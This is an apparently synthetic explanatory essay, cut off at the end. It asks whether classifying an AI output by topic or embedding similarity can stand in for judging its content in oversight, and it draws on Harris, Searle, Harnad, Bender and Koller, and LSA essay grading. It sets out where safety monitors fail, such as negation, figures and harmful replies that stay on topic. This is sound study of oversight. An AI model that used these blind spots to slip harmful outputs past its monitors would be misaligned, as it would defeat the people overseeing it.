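# Can classifying where an output falls substitute for understanding in oversight?

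## Placing an output and judging it

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces so that someone finds the bad outputs and acts on them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. A chatbot with millions of users produces far more text than any staff could read, so software often checks it first. Much of that software identifies what an answer is about, or which other texts it resembles, without determining whether the answer is right.

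Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to give an eight-year-old who has flu and a fever. The chatbot might reply "Give her paracetamol, not aspirin" or "Give her aspirin, not paracetamol." The first reply is sound, because the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Signs and symptoms* lists paracetamol and ibuprofen as medicines that can bring down a child's fever in flu. The second is dangerous, because doctors have linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a very rare condition that can follow flu or chickenpox and cause serious brain problems. According to *Reye's syndrome*, an advice page from Britain's NHS, nobody should give aspirin to a child under 16 unless the child's doctor prescribes it.

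A subject classifier is a program that assigns each text a subject from a list, such as medicine, law or cookery. It would correctly file both replies under medicine.

Placement means deciding where an output falls (its subject, its nearest texts, its group) without deciding whether it is true or harmful. Judging content means deciding whether what an output says is true, safe or good for the person who receives it. Someone who had never heard of Reye's syndrome could place both replies correctly without knowing which one to stop. The aspirin reply is an example of on-topic harm, which is harm from an output that stays within the subject it should address.

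### From text to position

A program must turn a text into numbers before it can compute with it. The crudest way is to count words, using a list with one slot for each word in the vocabulary, such as "aspirin" or "not". The two replies to the parent contain the same five words, so they become the same list. Newer systems mostly use an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that a trained model computes from the whole text, including its word order. Embedding models learn from large collections of text to give similar lists to texts that people use in similar ways. This approach draws on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, though philosophers and linguists dispute whether patterns of use carry meaning at all.

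The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point the same way. For embeddings a and b, each with n numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ², and |b| is the length of b, calculated the same way. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions.

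For example, two embeddings with only three numbers each might be a = (2, 1, 2) and b = (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The squares in each embedding add up to 9, so each has length √9 = 3. The cosine is the sum divided by both lengths, 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89, which means a and b are close together. For a and c = (−2, 2, 1), the sum is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and they are unrelated by this measure. Doubling every number in a would change neither cosine, because cosine depends only on direction.

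Much of the appeal of embeddings is their lower cost, as Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) explain in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*. A set of 250 exam answers contains 31,125 pairs, and asking a large language model to compare every pair would be expensive. An embedding model runs only once per answer, and comparing the resulting embeddings takes little computation.

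A classifier can use embeddings to identify a text's subject. People label some texts by subject, training finds the regions where each subject's embeddings lie, and a new text gets the label of the region its embedding falls in. If no texts are labelled, a program can group nearby embeddings into clusters for a person to name.

Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, built a filter for unsafe prompts this way. They trained an embedding model on prompts that people had labelled as safe or as one of several kinds of danger, so that prompts with different labels moved apart, and then trained a classifier on the result. The filter classified 88.8% of test prompts correctly. It matched filters with 7 billion parameters or more while using about 67 million. They chose not to use base models with extra training in spotting contradictions,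 because two contradictory statements probably belong to the same topical category. That reasoning is right for sorting by topic, and it also explains why the difference between the two aspirin replies is irrelevant to a topic classifier.

### Thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold score at which the classifier raises a flag. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter. The filter may give an email an estimated spam probability of 0.50 or 0.75, but it needs a threshold before it can move anything out of the inbox. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more ordinary mail.

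The same cosine value also means different things in different models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Human raters, using a scale from 0 to 1, scored 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or above. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, so most of the disagreement was a matter of scale. Tacheny largely removed this difference in scale by fitting a curve for each model that maps its cosines onto the human rating scale. This makes a threshold easier to interpret, but because the curve never reverses the order of two pairs, it can't correct a pair that the model has ranked wrongly.

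Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the detector flags; statisticians call it recall or sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs that the detector wrongly flags. Neither is the number a reviewer would most like to have, which is the chance that a flagged output is really bad. That chance also depends on how common bad outputs are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, gives the formula. Writing π for the share of bad outputs among all outputs:

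chance that a flagged output is bad = (π × coverage) / (π × coverage + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

π has a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by the software company ImproveIT Solutions, tested a commercial detector of fraud, gambling harm and bullying on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On English text, the detector flagged 88.6% of the harmful messages and 1.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, nearly 99% of flags are correct when harmful and harmless messages are equally common, but only about 41% are correct when one message in a hundred is harmful.

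### Same position, same verdict

A rule that flags outputs by position alone gives the same verdict to any two outputs in the same position. If one is harmful and the other is not, the rule is wrong about one of them. More training data will not help, nor will a better classifier that still uses only position, because position does not contain the information that distinguishes the two outputs.

The size of the problem depends on q, the share of harmful outputs in a given position. A rule that flags every output there is right about a fraction q of them and wrong about the rest, while a rule that flags none misses every harmful one. Flagging half of them at random catches, on average, half the harmful outputs and half the harmless ones, so a flagged output still has a chance q of being harmful. An overseer who sees a flag based only on position can therefore learn no more than that the output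 has a chance q of being harmful.

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them about medicine, and 100 of those medical outputs are harmful while all the other outputs are harmless. A rule that flags every medical output catches all 100 harmful ones, so its coverage is 100%. It also wrongly flags 1,900 of the 9,900 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of about 19%. The chance that an output is harmful is 1% (100 in 10,000) across all outputs and 5% (100 in 2,000) among flagged ones.

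This helps a reviewer choose what to read. The 2,000 flagged outputs include every harmful one, whereas 2,000 drawn at random from the whole set would include about 20 harmful ones. The reviewer still has to judge the content of the flagged outputs to recognise which are harmful.

The flag doesn't show whether a particular output is harmful, and nineteen in every twenty flagged outputs are harmless. An operator who blocked them all would withhold 19 sound answers about medicine for each harmful answer stopped, which makes sense only if letting one harmful answer through is more than 19 times as bad as withholding one sound answer. Blocking the whole subject would produce 1,900 errors, compared with 100 from blocking nothing. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) also separated placing outputs from judging them. It used topic clusters to find 15,555 health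 conversations among 202,590 real conversations, then used a separate language model as a safety judge, which rated roughly one in five of the health conversations high-risk.

Finer positions can make flags more accurate. Suppose 400 of the medical outputs concern doses for children, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful outputs. If only those 400 are flagged, each has a 20% chance of being harmful, but the other 20 harmful outputs are missed. Within the narrower subject, position still doesn't distinguish the 80 harmful outputs from the 320 harmless ones.

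Taken far enough, this would give every output its own position. Embeddings come close to that, since two different texts seldom get exactly the same list of numbers. The strict argument then no longer applies, but there is still a practical difficulty. The detector has to judge texts that nobody has labelled, and it can do so only by generalizing from labelled texts in similar positions. When harmful outputs lie right beside harmless ones, this works only if the embedding also contains some small, consistent difference between them that the detector can learn in training.

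A detector can use more than a message's topic. Tuzhykov's test set included 624 legitimate messages on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine fraud warning, and the detector flagged only 8 of them. A rule based on topic alone would have had no basis for separating them from the harmful ones. Language models wrote all the messages, though, which is a reason for caution about the result. On a small extra set from a model family that had written none of the others, coverage fell to 68%.

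### When position and quality come apart

Placement works to the extent that an output's position predicts its quality. If nearly every output in some region is bad, and nearly every bad output lies there, then knowing whether an output is in that region is almost as good as knowing whether it is bad. Placement becomes unreliable when an output's quality can change without its position changing much, and in ordinary language a very small edit can do that.

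Negation is the clearest case. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its simple negation. In eight of nine embedding models, the negation had a higher cosine similarity to the original than the paraphrase did, and in the ninth the two tied. This was a single example, and on a larger collection of close paraphrases the models placed the paraphrase nearer than the negation in 77% of cases. Giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond to negation improved the results considerably without retraining. The embeddings therefore do encode the word "not", but with little weight relative to the topic, which is suitable for a search engine but would be a problem in a medical safety check.

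Embedding models do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure (a 20% stake or a 5% stake). On average, the models placed the correct answer nearer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The questions came from finance, but Deng and colleagues say the problem also matters in clinical notes, where sentences reporting blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 are almost identical but describe very different patients.

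Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. For each, they wrote three near-copies containing an error, such as temperatures in Celsius where the formula needs absolute temperatures. The embeddings grouped the statements by wording rather than by correctness, so each correct statement landed beside its own three flawed copies and away from the other correct ones.

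Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer also compared embeddings with human marks on 992 handwritten solutions from a real thermodynamics exam, and here position did give some information about quality. Solutions with similar embeddings tended to have slightly closer marks, with a rank correlation of at most 0.198, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They call the resulting clusters "score-enriched but not score-equivalent" and recommend using them to organise human review, not to grade. The rise from 1% to 5% in the medical example is the same kind of enrichment.

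The difference between the two results presumably comes from how the texts were produced. Students who understand thermodynamics less well also tend to skip steps, choose other equations or leave parts blank. An embedding can capture these differences without capturing whether the physics is right. In the Carnot set, the wording stayed almost fixed while the physics changed, so these indirect signs of quality were missing. A link between position and quality that holds for one collection of outputs may therefore fail for another, most likely where the bad outputs are fluent, complete and worded like the good ones.

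## The dispute over whether patterns of word use carry meaning

Embeddings depend on patterns in how people use words. Linguists argued in the 1950s that such patterns reveal meaning, and psychologists tested the idea in the 1990s with a program that had processed an encyclopedia. Since 1980, critics have argued that a machine that has only symbols has no access to what the symbols are about. A program built on word patterns could still be useful for overseeing a chatbot if the critics are right, and might still be unable to judge content if they are wrong.

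### Harris, Firth and the company of words

The American linguist Zellig Harris set out the distributional case in his 1954 article *Distributional Structure*. A word's distribution is all the environments it occurs in, and an environment is the other words around it. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) retells his example of "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". People use "oculist" and "eye-doctor" in nearly all the same environments, but "oculist" and "lawyer" overlap only in part. Someone who knew none of these words could work out from enough text that an oculist is more like an eye-doctor than like a lawyer.

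Harris claimed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution" (quoted in Sahlgren 2008, *The distributional hypothesis*). A correlation allows exceptions, such as Harris's own example "bumped into a pole", which can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland. He wanted a science of language that didn't rely on meaning to explain anything, so he had little reason to specify what sort of meaning distributions reveal. Sahlgren calls the hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". A linguist who follows it will find differences in distribution, but can't tell from the hypothesis alone which differences of meaning they reflect.

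The field's best-known slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. He meant the words that habitually appear with it, as "silly" does with "ass". "Cows" often appears with "milk" and "tigresses" doesn't, which is enough to tell the two words apart. But Firth regarded this as only part of a word's meaning. He also wanted linguists to describe the "context of situation", which includes the people present, what they do, the relevant objects and the effect of the words.

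Brunila and LaViolette argue that computer scientists have cited Harris and Firth together for decades without noticing how much their views differed. In the case of the parent whose eight-year-old has flu, Harris would study the words of the exchange with the chatbot, while Firth would also consider the child, her age, and what the parent does after reading the reply. Most software that measures embeddings follows Harris, because it receives only the text.

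### A vocabulary test passed on text alone

Harris and Firth had no means of testing their ideas on millions of words. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, the psychologists Landauer and Dumais (1997) later applied latent semantic analysis to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. This method turns counts of which words occur in which passages into a list of a few hundred numbers for each word. The program received no pictures or sounds, and it ignored the order of the words.

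They then gave it 80 questions from the synonym section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question gives a word and four alternatives, and the candidate must pick the one closest in meaning. The program picked the alternative whose numbers had the highest cosine with those of the question word. It scored 64.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions. Wrong alternatives with higher cosines also tended to be chosen by more students, though the correlation was moderate (0.44).

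Landauer and Dumais thought this could help explain how children learn words so quickly. Older schoolchildren gain roughly 10 to 15 words a day, mostly from reading. Yet when researchers test children on the unfamiliar words in a passage, the children go from wrong to right on about one word for every 20 paragraphs they read. At that rate, a child who reads 50 paragraphs a day would learn only 2.5 words from them.

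As an explanation, they proposed that reading a paragraph also improves a reader's grasp of words that are not in it. "Gears" and "brakes" may seldom appear together, but both appear with "cars", so a passage about cars and brakes also helps the reader understand "gears". In a simulation of a twelve- or thirteen-year-old reader, each paragraph added to the vocabulary about 0.05 words that it contained and 0.15 that it did not. At 50 paragraphs a day, the total of 0.20 words per paragraph comes to 10 words a day.

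The result strongly supports the conclusion that text alone contains much of the information a person needs to pass a common kind of vocabulary test. Landauer and Dumais also suggested that human learning in general works by a similar mechanism, but a synonym test is weak evidence for this bolder claim. The test measures how well a program can match similar words, and a program could do this well without being able to tell whether any sentence is true.

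They acknowledged this limit, writing that usage and reference are two of the most important aspects of meaning and that their program's words referred only to other words. Still, they refused to dismiss its knowledge as a "statistical mirage". Many well-read adults associate Tahiti with breadfruit without knowing what breadfruit is. A child who has learned from conversation that a rabbit is a furry animal with ears needs to see only a few rabbits to connect the word to the animal. In their view, some words must be connected to things in the world, but most words can get most of their meaning from other words.

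### Why opposites end up close together

Sahlgren distinguishes two ways words can be related in text. Some words occur together, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in "the wolf is hungry". Others can replace each other, as "thirsty" can replace "hungry" in that sentence. A model that compares words by the words around them will put interchangeable words close together, and opposites are among the most interchangeable. For example, "hot" and "cold" can both describe tea, water and weather.

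A small invented example shows the effect. Say that in some collection of texts, "hot" occurs 6 times near "tea", 6 times near "water" and 7 times near "weather". "Cold" occurs 4, 4 and 7 times near the same three words. "Scorching" occurs 8 times near "weather" and never near "tea" or "water". The cosines are:

cos(hot, cold) = (6×4 + 6×4 + 7×7) / (11 × 9) = 97/99 ≈ 0.98

cos(hot, scorching) = (7×8) / (11 × 8) = 56/88 ≈ 0.64

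By this measure, "hot" is much closer to its opposite than to a word that means "very hot". Counting more neighbours would help a little, because "ice" presumably appears more often near "cold" and "oven" near "hot", and Harris's principle predicts some such difference. But "hot" and "cold" share so many neighbours that these few differences have little effect on the measure.

Sahlgren doesn't regard this as a defect. A linguist who uses distributions to discover which words are related starts without a list of synonyms and opposites, and people readily judge how similar two words are without asking what kind of similarity is meant. That is a fair defence of the method as a tool of discovery, but it is less reassuring for someone checking medical advice, because "aspirin" and "paracetamol" both fit the gap in "Give her some ___ for the fever." Landauer and Dumais themselves noted that the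 direction of a passage's list of numbers is roughly its topic.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle made an argument that applies to much more than word counts. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. To someone outside who reads Chinese, the answers look like those of a fluent speaker.

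Searle argues that he understands neither the questions nor the answers, and that a computer running a program handles symbols by their shape, just as he does. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. He sums this up by saying that a program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

Nearly everyone accepts that the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) separates Searle's claims and makes clear that the dispute is over what follows from this. The systems reply is that understanding belongs to the whole room, including the rule book, and the man is only one part of it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts another of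 his examples, a "Chinese gym" full of people who follow the rules together. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle saw no reason to think that the gym does.

Defenders of the systems reply are not persuaded. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) compares the case with genetics, where biologists often learn more from how a system processes information than from the molecules it is made of. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) calls Searle's reasoning arbitrary.

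The robot reply holds that if the rule book were put in a robot that walked around a market in Beijing, its symbols might become connected to the cabbages and coins they stand for. Searle answered that signals from the robot's cameras would reach the man in the room as further symbols, or "just more Chinese".

*Symbol grounding in computational systems* concludes that, after Searle's Chinese room argument, anyone who believes that a symbol-handling system understands must explain how it does. This seems about right. The argument gives a reason for doubt, but inferring that the whole system doesn't understand because the man doesn't relies on intuition, and people's intuitions about this differ.

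### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Harnad turned Searle's objection into a problem that engineers might solve. He asked how a system's symbols, whose meaning had so far been "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", could have meaning for the system itself. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one unknown string of characters, finds several more, and looks those up, but only ever finds more characters.

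English dictionaries have the same structure. A dictionary might define "fever" as "high body heat", "heat" as "the quality of being hot" and "hot" as "having much heat". A reader who already knows what heat feels like can learn "fever" from these definitions, but one who knows none of the words goes round in a circle. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links words to the words that define them, to study how knowledge could spread from words a reader already understands. Definitions can pass meaning from one word to another, but some of that meaning has to come from outside the dictionary.

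Harnad proposed to give symbols meaning through the senses, by connecting the basic ones to two kinds of non-symbolic representation: copies of how an object looks, sounds or feels, and detectors for the features that all members of a category share. A system could then name a horse because it can pick out horses, and it could learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes". Harnad's criticism is narrower than Searle's. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks as well as rule-based programs, while Harnad aimed only at rule-based programs and hoped that neural networks would connect symbols to what they stand for.

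People still make the grounding argument. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to machines that learn from text, arguing that "like symbols, text is ungrounded". Its example is the word "chair", whose meaning for people includes their experience of chairs.

Harnad's position is closer to Landauer and Dumais's than their reputations suggest. All three held that some words need a direct link to the world and that other words can get their meaning from those. They disagree about a system with no direct link at all. Landauer and Dumais would credit it with much of what people know about words, whereas Harnad would say its words mean something only to the people who read them.

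### Bender and Koller's octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

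The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks what B thinks, the octopus can get by with something like "Great job!", since B has often said that before. Later an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus will fail here because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and so can't work out how to use sticks against a bear.

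Their conclusion depends on two definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and what speakers intend to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a learner given only expressions cannot learn which intents they convey, however many expressions it sees.

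They allowed exceptions. A learner could pick up meaning from text paired with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend. They also discussed data sets in which people have labelled whether one sentence follows from another. These labels may provide a signal beyond form. Similarly, some computer code comes with unit tests, which specify the expected output for a given input. A learner that can recognise these as tests has some access to what the code does. The claim therefore concerns training on form alone and doesn't cover every system that people call a language model.

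The argument depends largely on its definition of meaning. If meaning is a link to intents about the world, a learner with no evidence about the world will struggle to acquire it. Opponents can therefore dispute the definition or argue that text contains more evidence about the world than the story suggests.

### Replies on behalf of language models

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the definition in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Understanding checkmate, for example, means knowing that the king is under attack, that no legal move saves it, and that the game is over. An octopus that overheard enough chess talk could learn all of this without being shown any object. On their account, researchers can't tell whether a model has meanings from the fact that it trained on text. They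 would have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another and whether those relations resemble the ones among human concepts.

This works best for words like "checkmate" and less well for words whose use depends on perception. The octopus might learn that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart lies slightly to the left. These relations would stay intact if left and right were swapped throughout, so the octopus couldn't tell from them which side is which. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that most of the meaning remains. That is true for many purposes, but probably not for a surgeon who has to operate on the correct side.

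Mollo and Millière accept the importance of reference, the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about, and argue that some language models may have it. They distinguish five things that people have called grounding, including links to the senses and links to other words, and hold that reference is the central one. In the philosophical theories they draw on, reference depends on a system's causal history. Roughly, a state can be about rain if it carries information about rain and the system came to have that state because it carries that information.

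A text-only model has an indirect causal link to rain, because people saw rain and wrote about it. Training on human feedback favours the answers that people rate more highly. It can supply the rest of what reference requires, because it favours internal states that help the model get facts about the world right. Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. But raters reward what seems right to them, so where they are often mistaken, training might shape a model to track their opinions about the world rather than the world itself.

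Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he argues that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes because it has no direct sensory connection between its words and their referents. But he admits that he is surprised by how much it can do, and he thinks nobody can yet explain it. He suggests that language at a very large scale has regularities that help ChatGPT, partly because the people who wrote the text had already grounded their words, and so the model can borrow meaning from them.

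### What the models of 2026 settle

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019, and got useless replies. Models in 2026 answer such requests sensibly, write working software and solve research problems in mathematics. This settles one part of the dispute against the critics, since a system that learned mostly from text need not fail as soon as someone asks it for something new and practical.

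The abilities of today's leading models don't settle whether form alone is enough to learn meaning, because developers also train these models on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller exempt much of this training from their claim. A fair test would need an equally capable model trained only on text, with no labels or feedback. Even then, defenders of the claim could say that the text contained hidden labels, such as the unit tests in published code.

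No ability a model shows can refute Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. For the same reason, the argument cannot be used to predict how a model will behave, which is what an overseer has to deal with.

### Three questions that the dispute merges

People who disagree about whether patterns of word use carry meaning are often answering different questions. One is whether text contains the information that fixes what words mean. Another is whether a particular measure, such as cosine similarity, extracts that information. A third is whether an overseer needs meaning at all, since a reliable sign of trouble might be enough. Searle's and Harnad's arguments, the octopus thought experiment, and the replies to them are mainly about the first question. Oversight depends more on the other two.

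Suppose the distributional side wins, and text does contain everything needed to fix meaning. A measure can still throw most of it away. Information theory states the limit exactly. Let H be whether an output is harmful, T the text of the output, and f(T) any score or position that a program computes from that text alone. Then:

I(H; f(T)) ≤ I(H; T)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a score can't hold more information about harm than the text does. It doesn't determine how much less the score holds, and the score may hold just as much. Latent semantic analysis matched college applicants on a synonym test, but it ignores word order. Like a plain word count, it puts the two replies about aspirin in the same position, so it can't separate the safe reply from the dangerous one, although the difference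 is plain in the text.

A project on Turkish vocabulary shows that results depend heavily on the choice of measure. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) wanted to group millions of terms by synonym. They report that raising the cutoff for cosine similarity, even to a high value such as 0.85, often fails to keep opposites out. So they trained a classifier that reads two terms together and labels them as synonyms, opposites or members of the same category (such as cats and dogs). It reached 90% on macro-F1, a score that combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and gives the three classes equal weight.

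The classifier learned from 843,000 labelled pairs, and Bender and Koller could count the labels as a signal beyond form, so its success doesn't show that text alone fixes meaning. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled about 827,000 of the pairs, so the score may partly reflect agreement with Gemini. The project does show that a low cosine score for a distinction (or a high one for its absence) reflects the cosine measure, and that another method may find the same distinction in the same words.

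Even if the critics are right that nothing that learns from text alone has any grasp of meaning, a program could still find a useful sign of trouble. After years of listening, the octopus might notice that messages with the word "bear" often come before a long silence on the line. It could then raise an alarm at the next such message without knowing what a bear is. The alarm would be useful if it caught most emergencies and rarely went off for nothing, and an observer could check both by counting, without relying on a theory of meaning.

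Searle's argument is an especially weak guide to choosing between tools. If it is sound, no program understands anything in his sense, whether it is a topic classifier, an embedding model, or a large language model asked to judge whether a reply is safe. But these programs differ greatly in which outputs they can tell apart, and the choice between them depends on those differences.

The critics' point about unfamiliar cases does apply to oversight. The octopus did well while A's messages resembled earlier ones, and a sign learned from past outputs can likewise fail when the wording or the danger is new. If A wrote about a wolf, and no wolf had come up before, an alarm tied to "bear" would not go off, while a person who knew what wolves do would worry at once. This is a reason to test signs on unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't show that every sign will fail on them. A capable model may handle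 many of them well, whether or not philosophers call that understanding.

Proving the distributional side right would not make an overseer reliable either, because understanding a sentence is different from knowing whether it is true or safe. A parent can understand every word of the aspirin reply without knowing about Reye's syndrome. The facts that make the reply dangerous may also lie outside it. "Give him aspirin" is bad advice for an eight-year-old with flu but may be ordinary advice for a 40-year-old man with a headache. An overseer who sees only those three words can understand them but does not know whom they are about, which is part of the context Firth wanted linguists to include.

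## Software that graded essays by their resemblance to other essays

Knowledge Analysis Technologies, the company Landauer worked for, sold an essay-marking program called the Intelligent Essay Assessor. It used latent semantic analysis, the method that had scored as well as college applicants on a synonym test. The program compared a student's essay with essays that people had already marked, and gave it a score like those of the essays it most resembled. Its scores agreed with those of human graders about as well as two human graders agreed with each other, but it also gave a top score to a history essay with its facts reversed.

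### From a table of words to a score

The method grew out of 1980s research at Bell Telephone Laboratories into why people struggled to find things in computer systems and the Yellow Pages. Landauer recalls in *Pasteur's Quadrant, Computational Linguistics, LSA, Education* that 100 people asked to name the same thing in one word would give about 30 different words. A search for exact words therefore missed much of what people wanted. Landauer's team needed a program that could match texts on the same subject even when their wording differed.

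Latent semantic analysis starts from a table with a row for each word and a column for each passage. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage, usually adjusted so that very common words count for less. A toy table might have three words and two passages:

| Word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| heart | 1 | 0 |
| cardiac | 0 | 1 |
| blood | 1 | 1 |

"Heart" and "cardiac" never occur in the same passage, so the cosine between their rows is 0.

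The next step is singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra that splits a table into independent patterns and ranks them by strength. Miller, in *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, writes the table A as a product of three smaller ones:

A = T × S × Dᵀ

T describes the words, D describes the passages, and S holds the strength of each pattern. Deleting the weakest patterns and multiplying again gives the closest approximation to A that the remaining patterns allow. The toy table has two patterns. The stronger one (strength √3, or about 1.73) is what the passages have in common, and the weaker one (strength 1) is how they differ. Keeping only the stronger one gives:

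| Word | Passage 1 | Passage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| heart | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cardiac | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blood | 1 | 1 |

"Heart" and "cardiac" now have identical rows and a cosine of 1, because both occur with "blood". A real table has thousands of passages, and Landauer found that 300 to 500 dimensions worked best. Keeping too many preserves chance differences in which words writers used, while keeping too few makes different words hard to tell apart, as it does here.

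The position of a whole passage is the sum of the positions of its words. Suppose that, in two dimensions, "war" is (3, 1), "followed" is (0, 1) and "depression" is (1, 2). Then:

war followed depression = (3, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 4)

depression followed war = (1, 2) + (0, 1) + (3, 1) = (4, 4)

The two sentences put the events in opposite orders, but a sum is the same in any order, so they get the same position. Johnson, in *Are computers better qualified than humans to grade student essay exams?*, says the real product also made no real distinction between "World War II came after the Great Depression" and the reverse.

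To score a new essay, the program calculated its cosine with essays on the same question that people had already marked. In a version that Miller describes, it then averaged the marks of the ten closest essays. If those marks were 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 4, the average would be 4.1. The length of the essay's vector (its list of numbers) also contributed to the score, as a rough measure of how much relevant material the essay contained. Another version used no marked essays and compared each student's essay with a short text by an expert.

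The commercial product added separate measures of style and mechanics (such as spelling and grammar). It also flagged essays that looked nonsensical, copied or stuffed with buzzwords.

### What agreement with human graders measured

In 1997 and 2000, Landauer, Foltz and their colleagues reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.89 between the method's scores and those of human graders. The correlations between two human graders' scores were 0.64 to 0.84.

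Miller also describes an earlier and smaller experiment, in which four history graduate students marked 24 essays about the Panama Canal. The program compared each sentence of an essay with the texts the essay's writer had studied and averaged the best matches. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.515 with the graders' marks. This rose to 0.608 when the program used only the ten source sentences that a grader had picked as most relevant. The graders' average correlation with one another was 0.584.

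These are good results for a program that ignores word order. They show that the software ranked essays much as people did, but not that either was checking facts. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, argues that human raters agree with the machines because test companies train the raters to score like machines, for example by telling them not to judge accuracy. By contrast, ETS (the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants) says its human raters can judge whether an essay's claims are factually correct.

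A rater who can judge an essay's facts may still not let them affect the mark. ETS's scoring program, e-rater, predicts human scores from measures such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary level. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) tested a version with no measure of what an essay was about. On GRE essays that ask for an opinion on an issue, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. They concluded that content had little importance in the human scores for this kind of test.

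That conclusion may not apply to a biology exam, where graders presumably care more about whether the student knows the subject. Miller cites studies in which human graders gave content much more weight than style or mechanics. But even there, a high correlation on ordinary essays doesn't show how the program would grade an unusual one.

### McGee's three tests

The makers of the Intelligent Essay Assessor claimed that it did more than match graders' scores. Their website said that it "measures factual knowledge based on semantic content". In 2001 McGee, who ran a college writing program, tested this claim in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*. McGee took three sample essays from the company's public demonstration page, altered them and submitted them there for new scores.

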